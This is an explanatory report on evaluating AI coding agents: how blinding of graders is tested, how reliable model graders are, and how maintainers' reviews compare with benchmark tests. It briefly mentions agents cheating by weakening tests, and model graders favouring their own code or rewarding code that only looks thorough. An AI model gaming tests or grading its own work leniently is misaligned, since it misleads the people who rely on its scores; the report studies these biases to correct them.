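Patches to real repositories seem to reveal less about which agent wrote them. Given only the added code, Ghaleb's classifier scored 0.59 at telling the five agents apart, compared with 0.89 for descriptions and commit messages on the same sample. A patch has to fit into code that someone else wrote, which may leave less room for the agent's own habits. But Ghaleb used general-purpose tools to represent the code and gave them only the first 4,000 characters of each patch, so a classifier built for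 this task might do better.

Graders have no such training, and the model graders that Barkhordar and Thapa tested mostly couldn't tell whether they had written a solution. Five models solved short Python exercises, and each then looked at one solution at a time and said whether it was its own. The models were right between 49% and 58% of the time, averaged over their own and other models' solutions, compared with 50% for guessing.

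When the models were shown their own solution beside another model's, their accuracy at picking out their own seemed to depend on the opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own work 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Most of the models were picking the longer and better documented solution, and Claude Haiku's solutions were usually longer than DeepSeek's and usually shorter than GPT-5's.

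In at least one case, a grader seems to have recognised which model wrote the code. GPT-5.3-Codex could tell Gemini 2.5 Flash's code from GPT-5's in 76% of pairs, while the best simple rule, such as choosing the longer program, was right in 53%. Most of the graders were small or fast models, and the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so newer graders may recognise more when given longer patches.

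### How often people guess the author

The Google experiment shows that people who know each other can often identify an author whose name is hidden. A browser extension hid the author's name in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers, and after approving each change, the reviewer was asked to guess who had written it. Reviewers guessed correctly in 77% of ordinary reviews, guessed wrong in 2%, and were too uncertain to guess in the rest.

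Google also has reviews in which a randomly assigned engineer checks whether code follows good practice in its programming language. Reviewers identified the author in only 5% of those reviews.

The most common clues were which part of the code had changed and what kind of change it was, followed by contact between the author and the reviewer, who were often on the same team. These clues matter less in a comparison of coding agents, because every agent works on the same tasks and none of them messages the grader. The random assignments are the closer parallel. However, an engineer who uses one of the agents every day may know its habits as well as a colleague's, so it is better to choose graders who don't use any of them daily.

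Results from academic reviewing are similar. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) covers three computer-science conferences that hid authors' names. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess of an author. When reviewers did guess, they were right 72–85% of the time. Self-described experts guessed more often than others but were no more accurate.

The Google engineers who reviewed code blind took about as long over each change as a control group that could see the names. Google later had to reverse the blind reviewers' approved changes no more often than before.

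### Testing the blind

The coordinator can check whether the blinding worked by asking each grader to guess which policy produced each submission, even when unsure. Graders guess after handing in all their grades and before anyone opens the key. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. A model grader can guess in a separate session with the same material.

Suppose that the graders are right about 31 of the 50 submissions. Coin tosses would give about 25. The blinding index puts this on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means that every guess was right:

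index = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1 = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

The formula follows from assuming that graders recognise a share q of the submissions and guess at random on the rest, which makes their expected share of correct guesses q + (1 − q)/2. Setting this equal to 0.62 gives q = 0.24. This is the result we would expect if the graders had recognised 12 of the 50 submissions and guessed half of the other 38 correctly.

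Fifty guesses are too few to tell whether the graders recognised any of the work. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.04 to 0.48, so they might have recognised none of it or nearly half. With 200 independent guesses and the same share correct, the interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.37, which would be good evidence of a leak.

The formula assumes equal numbers of submissions from each policy. If A had written 60% of them, a grader who always answered "A" would be right 60% of the time without recognising anything. Calculating the share of correct guesses separately for each policy and averaging the two corrects for this. Barkhordar and Thapa had to do this because two thirds of the single solutions they showed were by other models. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own, and a model that always answered "no" would have been right 67% of the time.

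A positive index can also appear when nothing has leaked. Suppose the graders expect A to be the better policy, so they guess "A" for every submission they passed and "B" for every one they failed. If A's pass rate is 70% and B's is 50%, they will be right about 70% of A's submissions and 50% of B's. That averages 60% and gives an index of 0.20, even though they didn't recognise either policy's style. The coordinator can check for this by computing the index separately for passed and failed submissions, which in this example would give zero for both groups.

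A strongly negative index is also a warning. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex two programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Claude's. It was right only 7.8% of the time, an index of −0.84. It could tell the two styles apart but swapped the names, perhaps because it associated Claude models with documented code, which Opus rarely produced here. A grader that made this mistake and favoured Claude would reward Gemini's work.

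When the index clearly differs from zero, the graders' reasons for their guesses may point to the leak. If the leak was removable, such as a forgotten log file, the coordinator can clean the copies again and give them to new graders. If it was the code's style, the evaluator should report the index with the results and check whether the gap between the policies is larger among the submissions that graders identified correctly.

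### Reformatting the code

An evaluator could try to hide style by making all the code look alike. Barkhordar and Thapa wrote a tool that deletes comments, documentation and type annotations, renames local variables to `v_0`, `v_1` and so on, and formats every program the same way. The programs passed the same tests as before. When the researchers repeated twelve of their recognition tests, the models did no better or worse than chance in ten of them.

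This hides the source from a grader that relies on surface features, but a trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's reformatted programs from other models' in 93–96% of pairs. When Tihanyi and colleagues used a tool to shorten the names in JavaScript programs, accuracy among the five OpenAI models fell only from 95.8% to 90.0%, because the classifier could also use the structure of the code.

Reformatting also removes much of what a reviewer is supposed to judge. Suppose policy A explains a strange workaround in a comment and policy B leaves it unexplained. After reformatting, the two patches look equally good, although a maintainer would prefer A's. In some of Barkhordar and Thapa's comparisons, about a quarter to a third of the pairs became identical.

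It can also break programs. An earlier version of their tool damaged import statements inside functions, and they had to repeat some of the grading. The risk is greater in a large repository, where some libraries read type annotations or documentation while the program runs. Asking another model to rewrite every patch would be riskier still, since the model could fix or introduce bugs and would replace the original style with its own.

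For most comparisons, running the project's own formatting tool on every submission is enough. This removes differences in spacing and line breaks that maintainers rarely care about. The heavier treatment suits graders who judge only whether the code is correct. It can also be used to check an ordinary grading, by having a second group judge the correctness of some of the submissions after the heavier treatment. If A's lead shrinks, comments and naming probably influenced the first group's verdicts.

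## How reliable model graders are

Blinding keeps a model grader from favouring an agent because of its name, but the grader can still misjudge one agent's code more often than another's. How often it makes mistakes depends on the model, its instructions and what the evaluator asks it to decide.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the grader is given the task description and one submission, and classifies the code as meeting the requirements or not. Researchers measure its accuracy by running it on code whose correctness they already know, usually from tests, and counting the false rejects and false accepts.

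In the second design, the grader sees the description and two submissions and picks the better one. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the submission that passes the tests or that a developer preferred. A careful evaluator shows each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The grader doesn't have to decide how good a submission must be to pass, but its answer doesn't show whether either submission works.

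The third design uses a rubric. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had one model study the repository before a second model graded anything:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository. It can read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the reference solution or the repository's history.
2. It writes about 20 short criteria and gives each a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). They cover where the patch makes changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening a test), and whether it should run properly.
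3. GPT-5 reads the issue, the rubric and the patch, and marks each criterion as met or not met. It doesn't run the code or see how the agent worked.
4. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

For the shop that wanted its orders in a CSV file, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A new command writes the orders to a CSV file | 3 | yes |
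| Names that contain commas are in quotation marks, as in the other exports | 3 | no |
| The existing exports still work as before | 2 | yes |
| The help text lists the new command | 1 | yes |

This patch scores 6/9, or 0.67. The request never mentioned quotation marks, so a model that hadn't looked at the other exports would probably have left out the second criterion.

To measure accuracy, Raghavendra and colleagues had a coding model attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times. They picked the patch with the highest score and ran the hidden tests on it. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed, for two coding models:

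| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a grader without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a grader with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfectly | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved roughly 60% of the possible improvement over random choice. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics without access to the repository, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-32B's patches, the area under the ROC curve was 0.886, so a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time.

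These results are good, but they only show how well a rubric ranks patches written by the same policy. Comparing policies also requires the grader to be equally strict with each, and this experiment didn't test whether it was.

### Correct code that graders reject

Model graders often fail code that does everything the description asks. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. They asked five models to judge every solution under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. These are the false-reject rates of three of the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short functions:

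| Grader | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

The longer instructions, which required graders to explain themselves, mostly made them stricter rather than more careful. GPT-4o accepted four faulty functions in the first column and none in the last, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones.

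Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would expose the fault. Another 14% relied on a requirement missing from the description, which is the same mistake as writing an overspecified test. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, though, because short descriptions can allow several behaviours. Jin and Chen acknowledge that the benchmark's "correct" solution may implement only one of them.

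Other graders are too lenient. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions and compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo did best overall, yet on Java it accepted 50% of the functions that failed the tests and rejected 28% of those that passed. Its agreement with the tests, measured by kappa, was 0.21 for Java and about 0.10 for Python.

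Those models are old and the programs are short. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports a better result for a grader of Linux kernel patches. People compared agents' patches for 79 bugs with the developers' own, and the grader agreed with them about 90% of the time. The grader's F1 score of 83% implies that only about a quarter to a third of the agents' patches matched the developers', so a grader that rejected every patch would have agreed about 70% of the time.

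Because these results vary so much, an evaluator can't assume that an error rate from another experiment applies to their own. Even a small change to the instructions, such as asking for a fix, can make a moderately strict grader reject most correct code.

Rubrics can also be too strict. When Raghavendra and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics to score the original human fixes, all of which pass the hidden tests, the average was only 0.82. The rubrics were often too specific about where the changes should go. One criterion, which the paper presents as a good example of detail, requires the patch to add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class. This is easy to check, but a patch that solves the problem elsewhere would lose points.

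Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria these patches had failed and classified 54% as useful, mostly because they pointed to a missed root cause or an untested case. It classified the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they were redundant or required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own work, and a human check might give a different split. Still, a low rubric score is a reason to re-examine a patch that passes its tests, but it shouldn't count as a failure by itself.

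### Agreement with developers

Evaluators also use model graders to judge qualities that tests can't measure, such as whether a developer would want the code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 graders could predict developers' choices. It used about 500 pairs of responses from each of three settings, in which developers had chosen between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers. The graders saw each pair in both orders.

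The table shows the highest accuracy any grader achieved in each setting, excluding pairs where reversing the order of the pair changed its verdict. The last column shows how often the majority of human annotators agreed with the developer.

| Setting | Best grader | Accuracy | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 66.7% |
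| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best graders were only 6 to 18 points better than chance. The human figures come from just 30 pairs per setting and could easily be off by 15 points. They still suggest that nobody can predict these choices very well, especially for edits.

The accuracy figures also don't show how often the graders changed their verdicts when the order was reversed. Mittal and colleagues report a second, lower figure for each grader, which appears to count a changed or invalid verdict as wrong. If so, we can use the two figures to work out how often each grader gave the same valid verdict in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on about 82% of the completions. Atla Selene 1, a model trained for grading, did it on only about 36% of the chat answers, so its winning score is based on about a third of the pairs.

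When graders and developers disagreed, the graders often gave different weight to the same qualities. In chat, graders put more weight on explanations than developers did, and less on details specific to the problem. With edits, they gave too little weight to clear, explicit code. If one policy writes long explanations and another keeps them short, a grader might favour the first for a quality developers care less about.

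These results don't show how well the graders can tell working code from broken code. A developer may prefer the less complete of two answers because it is easier to read, and a grader that chose the other one may still have assessed the code correctly.

### Changing one cue at a time

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues tested what sways a grader by changing only the text around the code. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The answers were new programs, repaired programs or unit tests. A short note in the instructions described each answer, and the flattering or distracting part always concerned the first one. For example, one note said that the first answer communicated "in a confident, constructive tone" and the second in a hesitant one.

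The effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, was extreme. These are its results when judging new programs:

| Note about the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | How often it chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92% |
| Long, detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 29% |

With the note about a confident tone, the grader chose the first program almost equally often whether that program was right or wrong, so the code barely affected its choice. If the correct program had always come first in the tests, the note would have seemed to make the grader much better.

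Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, which was harder to sway. Without any notes, it was right about 80% of the time on new programs, 83% on repairs and 77.46% on unit tests. A note saying that the correct answer came from the "well-known model" AlphaCode2, and the other from an anonymous system, raised its accuracy on repairs to 86% but lowered it on unit tests to 62.51%. (The paper's introduction attributes this fall to a different note, about formatting and trivia, but the results show 60.96% for that one.)

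The drop of 15 points is surprising, because a famous name should have made the grader more likely to choose the correct answer. The name changed many of the grader's verdicts even though it has nothing to do with the code. To save money, Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT model only with the correct answer first and the name attached to it, so we can't tell whether the name biased the grader against the named model or made it judge the tests less accurately.

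They also showed each pair to the graders twice under the same instructions. The GPT model gave the same verdict both times for 85% of new programs, 93% of repairs and 70% of unit tests. A grader can become more consistent but less accurate. With the note about formatting and trivia, the GPT model's consistency on unit tests rose from 70% to 82%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 61%.

Rubrics give more repeatable results, probably because each criterion is narrow. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 mark 100 criteria five times each, 98 received the same mark every time. But repeating the grading can't show whether the criteria are fair.

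### A grader's own code

An evaluator can delete notes and names, but the code itself may still appeal to a particular grader. Crupi and colleagues didn't tell their graders who had written each function, so any preference had to come from the code. They calculated a bias coefficient for each pair of grader and author:

bias = share of functions the grader passes − share that pass the tests

GPT-4-turbo passed 71% of its own Java functions when grading them, but only 30% passed the tests. The difference gives a coefficient of +0.41. On the other seven models' code, its coefficient ranged from +0.19 to +0.35. None of the other reliable graders in the study rated its own code more generously than every other model's.

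Crupi and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo's self-preference as statistically significant but negligible in size. They measured its size with Cliff's delta, which for pass/fail verdicts is the difference between two pass rates. By convention, a difference below about 15 percentage points is negligible. But two coding agents may be only five points apart, so a self-preference that is negligible by this convention could still reverse their ranking.

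GPT-4-turbo's coefficient for human code was −0.47, which means it rejected 47% of the human-written functions. Crupi and colleagues conclude that models are biased against human programmers, but part of this result comes from the formula. The human-written functions were the benchmark's reference solutions and all passed the tests, so a grader could only underrate them. The 47% is still higher than GPT-4-turbo's 28% false-reject rate for all correct Java functions, but the models' correct solutions were probably for easier tasks.

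The same study offers some evidence that surface changes can alter a verdict. The researchers took correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made edits that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of those verdicts might have changed even if it had graded the original code again, so the figures are upper limits on the effect of the edits.

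### The Faros audit

Faros AI sells comparisons of coding agents based on a company's own past work. One model explores the repository and writes a rubric, and another scores each patch from 0 to 1 without knowing which policy wrote it. Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes how the company looked for style bias in this blinded grader:

1. Collect patches that failed the benchmark's tests.
2. Keep only those that passed none of the task's tests, to remove patches that were partly successful.
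3. Group them by the policy that wrote them and compare the average scores.

The groups received different scores, though the scores should be similar if the tests are right and none of these patches works at all. On 217 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the highest average score for these patches was 0.86, for a model that solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that solved 33% had a lower average. On SWE-bench Verified, the averages of different policies differed by up to 0.35.

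A stronger model may fail in ways that are closer to a correct solution, which would justify a higher score. To reduce this problem, Faros AI compared the average scores of failed patches by the same model in different harnesses:

| Harness | With GPT-4o | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Tools | not tested | 0.62 |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.68 |

For both models, the highest and lowest averages differed by 0.21. The gap is large, and hiding the author's name can't remove it because the grader never saw the name.

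Comments don't appear to explain why some models received unexpectedly high scores, although those models also wrote more of them. When Faros AI added comments to failed patches, the average score changed by −0.009. Adding claims that the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the original comments changed it by −0.006. All three changes are indistinguishable from zero. Adding logging and error handling, which were also more common in the overrated models' patches, lowered the average score of 149 failed Python patches by 0.05, mainly because the grader judged that the patches did more than the task required.

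Faros AI concludes that the grader gives higher scores for something in the code's overall structure, as if it were giving credit for looking thorough. Faros AI reached this explanation by ruling out others and has not tested it directly. One way to test it would be to rewrite a failed patch in the style of another harness, confirm that it behaves the same way, and score both versions.

### How convincing the audit is

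The harness comparison doesn't isolate style as well as Faros AI suggests, because a harness also affects how well a model works. One harness may help a model find the right file and nearly fix the bug, while another leaves it editing the wrong file. The first patch would deserve a higher score even though both fail.

The groups may also cover different tasks. A policy that solves most of the easy tasks fails mainly on the hard ones, and rubrics for hard tasks may be stricter or more lenient than those for easy tasks. Comparing scores only on tasks that both policies failed would avoid this problem.

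A patch that passes none of the tests may still be mostly correct. The median SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, so a patch that handles nine cases out of ten can still fail it. Some of the patches may be fully correct, since Aggarwal and Hu flagged overspecified tests in both benchmarks. If a developer would accept a patch that fails only because its error message uses different words, the grader is right to give it a high score, but the audit counts that score as bias. Faros AI looked for patches that failed for mechanical reasons, such as a broken import, and found that they made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified. That check might miss patches that broke an unstated requirement.

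But unfair tests probably can't explain the whole gap. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, passing patches typically scored 0.85 or more and failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5, a difference of roughly 0.45. If Faros AI's grader scores patches similarly, unfair tests alone would produce the 0.21 gap only if correct patches were about 47 percentage points more common among one harness's failures than another's (0.21 / 0.45). A mixture of style, near misses and unfair tests seems more likely, but the published averages don't show how much each contributes.

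Li (2026) found a related pattern in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. Three models graded the published patches of 35 policies, all using versions of one harness, on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The graders were more likely to accept a patch that had failed the tests if a more capable agent had written it, even after Li adjusted for differences between tasks. This finding has the same weakness, since the mistakes of capable agents may be harder to spot, or more of their "failed" patches may be correct. Li treats the tests as a reference standard, not as the truth, and says that independent human review of the patches is still pending.

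Whatever the cause, it can mislead an evaluator who relies on the grader. Li had each of the three graders compare 20 pairs of related agent versions, such as a model and its successor, for a total of 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the grader's verdicts showed a clear improvement that the test results could not establish. In another part of the study, on customer-service tasks, one grader reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised one of them for a working habit that had no effect on the official score.

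Faros AI estimates that its grader can reliably distinguish policies whose scores differ by at least 0.07, equivalent to about ten percentage points in success rate, and it now treats smaller differences as ties. This is a sensible precaution, but the threshold probably won't carry over to other sets of tasks. According to Faros AI, the bias mainly affects failed patches, so it adds more to a policy's score when the policy fails more often. A bias of 0.21 on those patches would add about 0.04 to the overall score of a policy that fails 20% of its tasks, which is within the threshold, but about 0.13 if the policy fails 60%, which is well above it.

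### Swapping the order

When a grader chooses between two submissions, the evaluator should always show them in both orders. If the verdict changes, counting the pair as a tie is safer than dropping it, because dropping such pairs may leave a small and unusual sample, as happened with Atla Selene 1.

Swapping the order of the submissions cancels a grader's preference for the first or second position, but not a preference for long explanations, a certain coding style or a name left in a comment, because those features stay with the submission in either position.

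### Using graders from several companies

Using several graders helps most when they make different mistakes. If three graders each reject 15% of correct submissions and their errors are independent, a majority vote will reject about 6%. If they all reject the same submissions, the majority vote will still reject 15%.

The evidence suggests that model graders share many mistakes. The same four kinds of explanation for rejecting correct code were the most common in all five of Jin and Chen's models. The style effect remained when Faros AI changed the grading model, and all three of Li's graders on coding tasks made errors that depended on the agent. Using graders from different companies is still worthwhile when a policy uses a model from the same company as the grader, because it limits any self-preference. But shared mistakes make agreement among the graders weaker evidence that the code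 is correct.

### Letting the grader run code

A grader that can run code can check whether the bugs it reports are real. Jin and Chen built a simple version of this. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their system runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the system changes the verdict to a pass.

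Averaged over the five models, this cut the false-reject rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval. The false-accept rate rose by no more than 2.5 points for any model on any of the three benchmarks. But the system uses the same tests that the benchmark uses to define correct code, and an evaluator who has such tests hardly needs a grader to decide whether the code is correct.

Without trusted tests, the grader has to write its own, and these can be wrong too. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, choosing patches by an agent's tests worked less well than choosing them by rubric, and a simple combination of the two did better than either alone. The strongest use of grader-written tests is probably TestJack's requirement that every rejection rest on a witness test, which prevents the grader from failing a submission merely because the submission's logic looks suspicious.

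### Calibrating on trusted tests

The evaluator can also measure the grader's errors on tasks that have reliable tests, then use those errors to adjust the grader's scores on other tasks. Faros AI does this for close comparisons and reports that the adjustment recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost to style bias.

The grader's error rates have to be measured on the agent versions being compared. Li tried correcting the scores of new agent versions with error rates measured on the old ones, and the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The new versions produced different patches, the grader made different mistakes on them, and the correction magnified the mismatch.

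Measuring each policy separately takes a fair amount of data. If the true false-reject rate is 15%, a sample of 100 correct submissions estimates it with a margin of error of about seven points. With samples of that size, a five-point difference between two policies' false-reject rates would be hard to detect.

The tests used for calibration also have to be fair. If they reject one policy's correct patches for breaking unstated requirements, the evaluator will think the grader is too generous to that policy and lower the policy's score. This adjustment would introduce the bias it was meant to remove, so the evaluator should check the tests against the specification before using them to correct a grader.

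## Human reviewers as the standard of comparison

Evaluators check tests and model graders against human experts, so it matters how consistent the experts are. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review patches by AI agents mixed with human patches that their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches had been merged, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

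### The METR study

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 original human patches, covering 95 tasks. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models with a single harness, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR deleted leftover debugging files from the AI patches because nobody had told the agents to clean up. It then uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository in its historical state, so that maintainers could review the patch on GitHub as usual. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which ones, or that the projects had already merged the human patches.

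The reviews came in waves, and no task appeared twice in the same wave. A maintainer still saw several patches for the same task over time, which could have made later reviews harsher or more lenient. METR tested for this and found no sign of it.

The maintainer reviewing each patch accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. In the main analysis, METR used the 265 AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed them. On average, the share of tasks for which the agent's patch passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share for which maintainers accepted the patch. After METR adjusted for the 68%, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

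### Adjusting for the human patches

If maintainers reject about a third of the patches that their own projects once merged, they probably reject some equally good AI patches too. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches. If maintainers accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is:

34% / 68% = 50%

Test scores don't change, because all the human patches pass the tests. If this agent had passed the tests on 60% of tasks, the adjustment would shrink the gap from 26 points to 10.

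The adjusted score equals the true share of acceptable patches if maintainers accept 68% of acceptable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. The study can't confirm either condition. The rejections of human patches may also have been justified, since a project's standards can rise over the years. But maintainers judged the human patches to be on average 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned small points on which reviewers differ. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, list four such matters of taste: complexity, comments, modularity and readability.

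The 68% is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR's two published gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. With those averages, the adjusted gap would still be large across this interval, at 16 points if the true baseline were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%.

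An evaluator who only wants to rank agents can skip the adjustment, because dividing every acceptance rate by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

### How the reviews differed from real ones

Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. In a real project, a maintainer who dislikes a variable name asks for a change and usually gets it. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and expects that better prompts and feedback would fix many of the problems. It also doesn't claim that it compared AI with humans on equal terms or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It concludes that someone who reads a 60% benchmark score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is.

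The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automatic checks that run on every proposed change. METR instead told them that the patches had passed tests, which may have made them less suspicious of bugs. It also asked them not to object when a patch came without new tests, which favoured the agents. But the missing checks may have hurt the agents, because in a real project those checks would flag formatting mistakes before a maintainer looked at the patch.

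Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which are in their projects' public history. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. METR also acknowledges that the style of AI code could reveal its source, which could matter because reviewers say they treat AI code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated their willingness to accept human and AI revisions that had passed automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. Experiments with false labels have mostly found smaller effects than such surveys suggest, but METR's maintainers could have had the same reluctance.

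The assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests is also doubtful. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches from 27 tasks and found valid patches for only one task, but it hadn't chosen the patches at random. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, looser tests added 7 to 12 points to each agent's score. If METR's agents lost as many points to unfair tests, and maintainers would have accepted half of the patches that failed unfairly, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 5 to 9 points.

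The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may reflect one strict person.

All five models are now old, and the study provides little evidence of how newer ones would do. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

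### Correct code that maintainers reject

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two reasons concern correctness, which means doing what the specification requires without breaking anything else. To be mergeable, a patch must also meet the maintainer's other requirements, such as following the project's conventions and keeping the change small.

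A specification-based test can measure correctness. When a maintainer finds a bug in a patch that passed, a better test could have found it too. But no test of behaviour can detect that a patch copies forty lines of code instead of calling an existing function, because both versions do the same thing.

An earlier study by METR (2025), on 18 tasks from two large repositories, found that agents often wrote working code that wasn't usable as it stood, because of formatting, missing tests or poor quality. In the 2026 study, maintainers found both bugs and poor code quality in patches that had passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing patches for bugs. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

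These differences can change a ranking. METR estimated a time horizon for each model, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
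| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the order of the models with horizons of 2 to 6 minutes is uncertain. But GPT-5's drop in rank is consistent with the complaints about its code quality.

Some newer benchmarks try to measure mergeability directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers built for the company Cognition. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Tests and scripts check everything they can, including whether the patch stays within a size limit and whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as they should. A model grader judges the rest, such as readability.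 According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

In one task, the agent has to add a `LOG_WARNING()` function and use it for every warning in a C++ program. The maintainer wanted a single call for each multi-line warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to standard error. Both versions print the same text today, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, Claude's version will split the message between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch fails.

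It is sensible for a maintainer to care about this, but it isn't obvious that the agent could have known it would decide the verdict. The instructions were to use the function for every warning message, which could mean every line or only the line with the prefix. Mergeability criteria can therefore be overspecified, just as tests can, and they also need to be compared with the specification.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports correctness and mergeability separately for recent models. A basic solve must pass all the behavioural tests. A tasteful solve must also satisfy a rubric and pass checks on unnecessary code, project conventions and quality relative to an expert's solution.

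| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% |

Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-5.6 Terra by nearly 20 points on correctness alone, but the two are level when taste is also scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge taste. Snorkel AI calibrated their thresholds against human reviewers, but if the judges prefer code in the style of their own companies' models, that could produce the same pattern. Blind human reviews of some passing patches from Gemini and Terra would help rule this out.

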